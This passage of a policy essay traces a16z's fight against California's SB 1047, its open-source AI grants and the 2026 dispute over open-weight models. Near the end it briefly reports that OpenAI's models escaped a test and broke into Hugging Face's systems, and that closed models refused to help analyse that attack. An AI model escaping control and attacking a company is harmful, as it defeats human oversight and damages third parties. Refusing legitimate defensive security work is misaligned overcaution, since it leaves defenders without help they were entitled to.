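In the last part of its letter, a16z argues that SB 1047 "privileges closed-source models", citing as its main evidence an advisory committee on open source AI. The firm feared that courts would treat the committee's guidelines as extra rules for open developers. But the bill asked the committee to write guidelines for open models that lacked the ability to cause critical harm, and to advise on incentives such as tax credits. a16z was right that these were slight benefits, since the legislature would have had to pass any tax credit separately, but the committee was a weak reason to call the bill hostile to open models.

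A better argument, which the letter hardly touches, is that SB 1047 could have deprived independent developers of open models without ever applying to them. Fine-tuners depend on a few rich companies to publish weights, and the bill would have made those companies answerable for what others did to their models. That duty is much harder to meet for a company that publishes weights than for one with a closed model, because it can't monitor its users or cut them off. If its lawyers decided that the risk was too great, it would stop publishing. The California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly that liability for downstream uses would impede companies' "ability to open-source their models". Li likewise predicted that developers would "pull back and act defensively".

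The committee supported the bill but had a similar doubt. Under the fine-tuning threshold, the original developer had to guarantee that the model would stay safe after additional training equal to nearly a third of the original. Yet OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens. The committee wrote that it was "not clear" that such a guarantee was possible.

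Wiener replied that the bill required reasonable precautions, not zero risk. He said developers would have to test only models more powerful than any yet released, and the largest companies had already promised the White House they would run such tests. He added that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer for negligence, whatever the model's size.

a16z objected to the last point that contracts between developers and users usually rule out negligence claims for purely economic loss. That is true of many business disputes, but the victims of a biological attack would have signed no contract with the developer, and their losses would not be purely economic. Wiener was therefore right that some liability existed already. But he had also called this area of law "new and unsettled", and a statute that expressly names altered copies gives a prosecutor a much clearer case than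 a general duty of care does.

Before publishing its weights, a company would probably have had to fine-tune its model the way an attacker might and test the result. The company could have published if the tests showed that the altered model couldn't help someone kill large numbers of people, but the bill would have stopped the release if they showed that it could, as Wiener intended. The indirect argument is strongest for models with inconclusive test results, which a cautious lawyer would advise against publishing. Nobody knows how many such models there would have been, because the bill never took effect.

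### The August amendments and the veto

Wiener amended the bill again on 15 August. Writing on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, Calvin lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

| Issue | Text of 3 July | After the August amendments |
|---|---|---|
| When a fine-tuner becomes a developer | 3 × 10^25 operations, adjustable from 2027 | Never for less than $10 million of computing, a figure no agency can change |
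| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| False statements to the state | Perjury | Existing law on false documents |
| Civil penalties | For any breach of the safety duties | Only after harm, or with an imminent risk of it |
| Harm done with an altered copy | Caused or enabled by the model | Caused or materially enabled by the developer |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Existing Government Operations Agency |

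These changes met many of a16z's objections, including those about perjury and the power of the new agency. They also made Wiener's July description of the penalties roughly correct. The $10 million minimum ensured that the bill would not cover individual fine-tuners.

Under SB 1047, responsibility would pass to a fine-tuner who spent more than $10 million, as Gandhi explained for another sponsor in *Setting the Record Straight*. This did little to protect the company that published the original weights. Removing a model's refusals can cost a few hundred dollars, so the original developer would have stayed responsible in the cases people feared most. The "materially enabled" test helped more, because it excused a developer whose model had made no real difference to the attacker.

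a16z kept campaigning for a veto. Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, accused the firm of making things up about the bill. The letter of 2 August does contain plain errors about who the bill covered, though they don't prove that its writer meant to deceive.

Both houses passed the final bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. These reasons were mostly different from a16z's, and he did not mention open models or startups. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and rejected the view that the state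 had no role in regulating such risks.

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 was an awkward victory for independent developers. They were exempt from the bill because it did not cover small models, and Newsom considered that a flaw. Only his complaint about high-risk settings resembled a16z's position.

### "Regulate use, not development"

In its August letter, a16z wrote that lawmakers should penalise "bad conduct" and leave the technology alone, and that governments normally regulate a product when a company offers it to consumers, not while engineers are developing it. It also warned that compliance costs would end up "handicapping entrepreneurs and open source projects to the benefit of big tech". a16z was now making one argument for both startups and open source, which the Little Tech Agenda had not connected.

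By 2025 the firm had a slogan for this position, "regulate use, not development". A law that punishes only harmful uses would spare startups and developers who publish weights, but also large developers such as Google and OpenAI. At least one big company agreed by November 2024, when Microsoft and a16z issued a joint statement asking for rules aimed at the misuse of AI and for the freedom to use open source models.

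After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier models, and Wiener's next bill, the lighter SB 53, passed the Senate 37–0 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Newsom signed it in September 2025 as the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025). It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but leaves out the shutdown duty and the responsibility for derivatives that had worried open source developers. Collin McCune, a16z's head of government affairs, acknowledged that the law made some allowance for startups, but objected that it regulated development and that a state had passed it.

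The firm was harsher about New York's RAISE Act, a similar law for the largest developers. Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, called it "stupid". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

a16z's main aim has since been a federal law that overrides such state laws. The letter to Wiener had already argued that SB 1047 unconstitutionally burdened trade between states. A startup does have good reason to prefer one set of rules to fifty, but if Congress cancels the states' rules and puts little in their place, the result is close to the "no regulatory barriers" that Andreessen asked for in 2023. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that December, but an order can't repeal a state's statute,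 so the firm still needs Congress.

a16z has also spent heavily on elections. Karpf put its political donations at nearly $50 million between December 2023 and July 2024, most of it for Fairshake, a political action committee (PAC) that campaigns for the cryptocurrency industry. In August 2025, a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of PACs focused on AI, with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

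## How grant recipients figured in the argument

In its policy documents, a16z argues on behalf of open source developers in general. It seems never to have told a legislature about particular grant recipients, such as Eric Hartford or the developers of vLLM, and what a licensing or liability rule would do to their work, though they would have made useful witnesses. The few recipients who commented on regulation did so on their own.

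### a16z's policy documents

a16z does not mention the grants or any recipient in Andreessen's Senate statement, the Little Tech Agenda or the August 2024 letter on SB 1047. No mention has turned up in its evidence to the House of Lords either.

In March 2024 the firm also sent a comment to the NTIA, which had asked what the government should do about open weights and received 362 replies. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, a16z advised the agency to be wary of generalised claims about the risks of open models, especially from AI companies that want protection from competition. The firm added that open models benefit from the expertise of the wider AI community. This two-sentence summary doesn't mention the grants, but it could easily have left out a passing reference.

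In December 2025, a16z left its own grant program out of its advice to the federal government on how to speed up American science. In *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), the firm asks for a public cluster of about 10,000 advanced GPUs, with affordable access for academics, students, nonprofits and startups. It also asks for public funding for research that improves open models, datasets and tools. a16z had given this "resource gap" as its reason for starting the grants, which had been filling a small part of it for two years. The firm did disclose that it is a leading investor in open source AI developers.

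The request is also a change from 2023, when Andreessen wanted startups to get no government help. It wouldn't obviously help a16z's first grant recipients, since the list of those who would get access doesn't include people who fine-tune models at home without belonging to a university, nonprofit or startup.

When a16z claimed support for its views, it cited better-known names than its grant recipients. It told Wiener that "nearly every major developer and investor" in AI had concerns about SB 1047. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who opposed the bill, thanked Martin Casado for organising "significant community efforts" against it, but there is no evidence that Casado recruited people through the grants.

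a16z's podcasts are much the same. Casado and Anjney Midha discussed open source policy at length in August 2025, and the description of the episode by Casado and colleagues does not mention the program, though someone may have brought it up in conversation.

The reason may be that different teams were involved. The infrastructure team ran the grants, while the firm's legal and government affairs staff signed the 2025 submission. The firm may also have found it awkward to introduce lawmakers to a developer known for removing refusals from models.

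### Jeremy Howard's case against licensing

Jeremy Howard probably wrote more about regulation than any other recipient. He co-founded the teaching and research group fast.ai and now runs an AI lab called Answer.AI. Clark listed the August 2023 projects without names, but the grant for adapting models to particular industries almost certainly went to Howard.

Howard (2023) set out his case against licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* on 10 July 2023, seven weeks before a16z announced the program, so the grant can't have produced those views. a16z may have chosen him partly because it liked them, but there is no evidence of that.

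Howard was answering a white paper, "Frontier AI Regulation", which proposed safety standards for the most advanced models and a way to enforce them, possibly licences. He starts from the claim that nobody can make a general-purpose tool, whether a model, a computer or a pen, safe against every misuse. A regulator who insists on safety must therefore keep the model itself from the public and allow only a restricted service such as ChatGPT. Some people inside the companies would still have the full model, and if AI becomes as powerful as the supporters of licensing fear, they would have enormous power over everyone else. Others would try to join them by stealing the weights or by spending the roughly $100 million that Howard thought it cost to train a model. The licensing board would itself become "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

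Howard's argument is better than Andreessen's warning about cartels, because it doesn't depend on the danger being small. But a model powerful enough to let a few companies dominate society is presumably also powerful enough to let a few criminals do great harm. Howard replies that most people are good and would use open models to protect each other. That is plausible for hacking, where many defenders can find and repair weaknesses, but less so for an engineered disease, where one attacker needs to succeed only once. He suggests securing the equipment an attacker would need, such as machines that print DNA. He admits this would be a big job, but thinks it would be smaller and less intrusive than policing the world's computers.

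Howard also wanted more regulation than Andreessen did. He supported the European Union's planned rules for high-risk uses of AI, and wanted disclosure, and in some cases safety checks and audits, before anyone connected AI to sensitive infrastructure. One of his headings, "Regulate usage, not development", nearly matches the slogan a16z was using by 2025.

On 29 April 2024, in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, Howard (2024) compared the creator of a model to the creator of a word processor or web browser, who can't ensure that nobody misuses it. If such people were liable, he argued, only big businesses with legal teams could afford to make general-purpose tools. He also thought the definition of a covered model was so broad that it could include many harmless open models. The usual answer, as in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, was that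 only companies training giant models needed to worry. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, quoted his submission on a campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, but introduced him as a co-founder of Answer.AI, not as someone a16z had supported.

By 17 June he had almost the opposite complaint. Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, argued that the bill would cover hardly any large models. Its definition of an AI model described something that influences the world, and a newly trained base model only predicts missing words. If legislators closed this gap, he wrote, they would block all large open releases. (He later added that, according to the Assembly's privacy committee, the original definitions were about whole systems, as he wanted.)

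Howard's solution was to separate release from deployment. Releasing a model means giving other people the weights and code, and deploying it means running it as part of a product or service. He would regulate only deployment, but would count a company's internal use of its own models as deployment. That goes further than a16z, which had told Wiener that governments normally regulate a product when a company offers it to consumers.

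A deployment rule suits hospitals and banks, because inspectors can visit them and they have a lot to lose. It does much less to stop someone who downloads the weights and runs them in private to plan a crime. Prosecutors can charge that person afterwards, but they could do that without the rule.

### Nous Research and the other recipients

Nous Research almost certainly received the August 2023 grant for new fine-tuned language models. Two of its members, Bowen Peng and Jeffrey Quesnelle, appeared on an a16z podcast with Midha on 27 September 2024, two days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. a16z calls the group's Hermes models "neutral" and free of guardrails in *DisTrO and the Quest for Community-Trained AI Models* (Peng, Quesnelle and Midha, 2024).

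Quesnelle worried more about Meta than about any legislature. Nous builds on models that large companies publish, and he asked, "What if we don't get Llama 4?" He called this an existential threat because the closed companies would keep improving. Nous couldn't replace the missing model itself, since it didn't have the 20,000 high-end chips he thought it would need. His answer was DisTrO, a method that makes it much faster to train a model on computers connected only by the internet, so that volunteers could pool their chips.

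Quesnelle's fear supports the indirect argument against SB 1047, that the bill might have persuaded a company like Meta to stop publishing weights. It also shows that Meta could stop for commercial reasons, which no campaign against regulation would prevent. If volunteers could train a leading model using DisTrO, regulators would need to watch more than a few companies with enormous data centres. Howard had predicted this in 2023, suggesting that video game players might lend their graphics chips to open source projects.

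Hartford's view that whoever runs a model should decide what it refuses is also a policy position, though he gave it to explain his project, not to comment on a bill. Most of the other recipients seem to have taken no public position on licensing or liability. None seems to have publicly opposed a16z on either, and Howard's support for rules on high-risk uses comes closest to disagreement.

### Investments in recipients' companies

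The grants gave a16z no stake in the recipients' work, but the firm later invested in two companies that grew out of projects it had funded.

LMArena runs a website where people compare answers from different models and vote for the better one. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a side project within LMSYS, according to Contrary Research. That December, Bornstein and Radovanovic named three people for the LMSYS grant, including Wei-Lin Chiang, who helped start the project. Seventeen months later, Chiang was LMArena's chief technology officer, and VCAonline reported that a16z was a founding investor in the company's $100 million seed round. In his announcement, *Investing in LMArena*, Midha (2025) described the company's origins as a Berkeley research project but did not mention the grant.

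The other is Inferact, which the maintainers of vLLM founded to support their free software and build a commercial version. Temkin (2026), in *Inference startup Inferact lands $150M to commercialize vLLM*, reported that a16z and Lightspeed Venture Partners co-led the round, which valued the company at $800 million. This time the firm mentioned the grant. Bornstein, Cui and Raghuram (2026), in *Investing in Inferact*, wrote that the vLLM team had received the first Open Source AI Grant and held its first meetup in a16z's office. So a16z does refer to the program outside its grant announcements, but in explaining an investment.

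A grant was evidently a good way to meet founders early, but it didn't guarantee a deal. Ying Sheng and Lianmin Zheng had shared in two grants, for LMSYS and SGLang, but when SGLang became a company called RadixArk, Temkin's sources named the venture firm Accel as the lead investor. Other investors also sought out grant recipients. Sequoia Capital, for example, supported vLLM's developers through a fellowship in 2024. LMSYS and vLLM were so well known that a16z would probably have heard of them without giving them grants.

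These investments make a16z's interest in the policy debate more direct than it was in 2023. Customers use software like Inferact's to run models, mostly open-weight ones, on computers they control, so a law that reduced the supply of those models would hurt the company. a16z doesn't deny having such an interest. Casado and Midha described open source in August 2025 as "not just ideology, but business strategy", and the firm disclosed its AI investments in the first paragraph of its December 2025 submission. In its comment to the NTIA, the firm accused its opponents of self-interest too, saying that closed companies were exaggerating risks to keep out competitors.

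Midha also had a financial interest on the other side of the argument. He had invested his own money in Anthropic, according to *Anjney Midha*, his profile on a16z's website.

### The 2026 dispute over restricting open weights

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. Forlini (2026) wrote in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that the aims of the ban would be to prevent a crippling cyberattack and protect the American lead.

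On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter against such restrictions. It argues that open weights lower costs, increase competition and let customers control their own data. It asks the government to pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, expand researchers' and startups' access to computing, and avoid "premature restrictions". a16z signed the letter, and two days after its publication Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini (2026) made a similar case in *Ben Horowitz*, on the firm's podcast.

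More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. At least seven have a connection with the grants:

| Signatory | Connection | Batch |
|---|---|---|
| Nous Research | Recipient (almost certainly) | August 2023 |
| Inferact | Founded by vLLM's maintainers | August 2023 |
| LMSYS | Recipient | December 2023 |
| SkyPilot | Recipient | December 2023 |
| Arena | Apparently LMArena, which began within LMSYS | December 2023 |
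| Open WebUI | Recipient | June 2025 |
| RadixArk | Grew out of SGLang | June 2025 |

Their signatures show that they agreed with the letter, and they had their own reasons to. SkyPilot and Open WebUI make software for running models, which is much less useful if there are few good models to download. Nothing suggests that a16z asked them to sign or that a grant changed anyone's mind. a16z also partly owns Inferact and LMArena, so their support is less independent of the firm's than the others' is. Hartford, Durbin and Pliny did not sign, but the signatories are companies and organisations, so their absence is not evidence of their opinions.

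The signatories defend distillation, the use of one model's output to train another, as a normal technique that lawmakers shouldn't confuse with theft. This defense matters especially for recipients like Durbin, whose airoboros used distillation on a small scale with OpenAI's models.

The letter doesn't fit the story of small developers against large companies. Microsoft organised it, Amazon signed it, and Google and OpenAI joined within days, although both mostly sell access to closed models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* suggested that a company's business model helps predict its position, since Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run. By that reasoning, Google and OpenAI should have stayed out. Forlini guessed that OpenAI feared the government would decide which models companies may offer. In June, the administration had effectively forced two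 of Anthropic's models off the market.

Anthropic didn't sign the letter for open weights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that he opposed a ban on open models, which he called protectionist and ineffective. He wanted limits on chip exports to China, a crackdown on large-scale distillation and stronger safety tests for all models, open and closed. The next day 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published another letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) recounts in *Open letters about AI development* that they asked the American government to support an international effort to make it possible to deliberately slow automated AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it a few days after his company had signed the letter for open weights.

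### What easily altered models are evidence for

In his June 2024 article, Howard used one of the Dolphin models as an example. It was built from Qwen 2, a Chinese model whose developers had trained it to follow the Communist Party's line. Qwen 2's answers stated that Taiwan had never been a country and that reports of detention camps in Xinjiang were a lie. The Dolphin version's answers described Taiwan as a sovereign state with disputed status, and stated that an estimated one million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims had been detained. The additional training took about 0.03% as long as Qwen 2's original training.

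At that point, SB 1047 would have made the original developer responsible for an altered copy of a model unless someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the computing power used to train the original. Dolphin's fine-tuning used about 1/800 of that amount, so Qwen's developers would have been responsible for opinions Dolphin expressed that they had worked hard to prevent. Howard thought this absurd. He also wrote that a few hours on one modest computer can entirely change the behaviour of any model, and called this a "two-edged sword".

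People who want safeguards can use the same example. If a few hours of training can remove propaganda from a model, they can also remove its refusal to help with a weapon, so a company's assurance that its open model is safe holds only until somebody retrains it. Howard and his opponents agree about the technology but disagree, mostly about how much harm the strongest altered copy could do, and so about whether to hold the original developer responsible.

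Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that if a model's risks are extreme enough to outweigh the benefits of openness, its developer should not publish it, "at least not initially", and should look for other ways to share it.

The NTIA considered three policies for the most capable models: restricting open weights, monitoring them while building the ability to respond, or accepting or promoting openness. On 30 July 2024 the agency chose monitoring (NTIA, 2024), so open weights stayed unrestricted, as a16z wanted. But the firm had also advised the agency to be wary of calls to treat open models differently from closed ones, and the agency decided to monitor open models in particular.

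The models have become much more capable since then, so the same few hours of fine-tuning can now produce a more dangerous copy. The signatories of the 2026 letter admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway and that defenders need models just as good.

They had a recent example from that month, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, closed models refused to help on security grounds, so it ran open models on its own computers. This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need open weights, but it doesn't show that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. Amodei thought it at least as likely that attackers would gain more.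 The break-in also showed what a leading model could do to a real company, and nobody could switch off an equally capable open model.

Amodei asked for safety tests before models are released, a requirement that would apply mainly to the few companies that train them. SkyPilot and Open WebUI would have nothing to test, though they might have fewer models to run. As with SB 1047, the tests would have to include copies altered so that they no longer refuse requests, like those Hartford and Durbin had been publishing since 2023.
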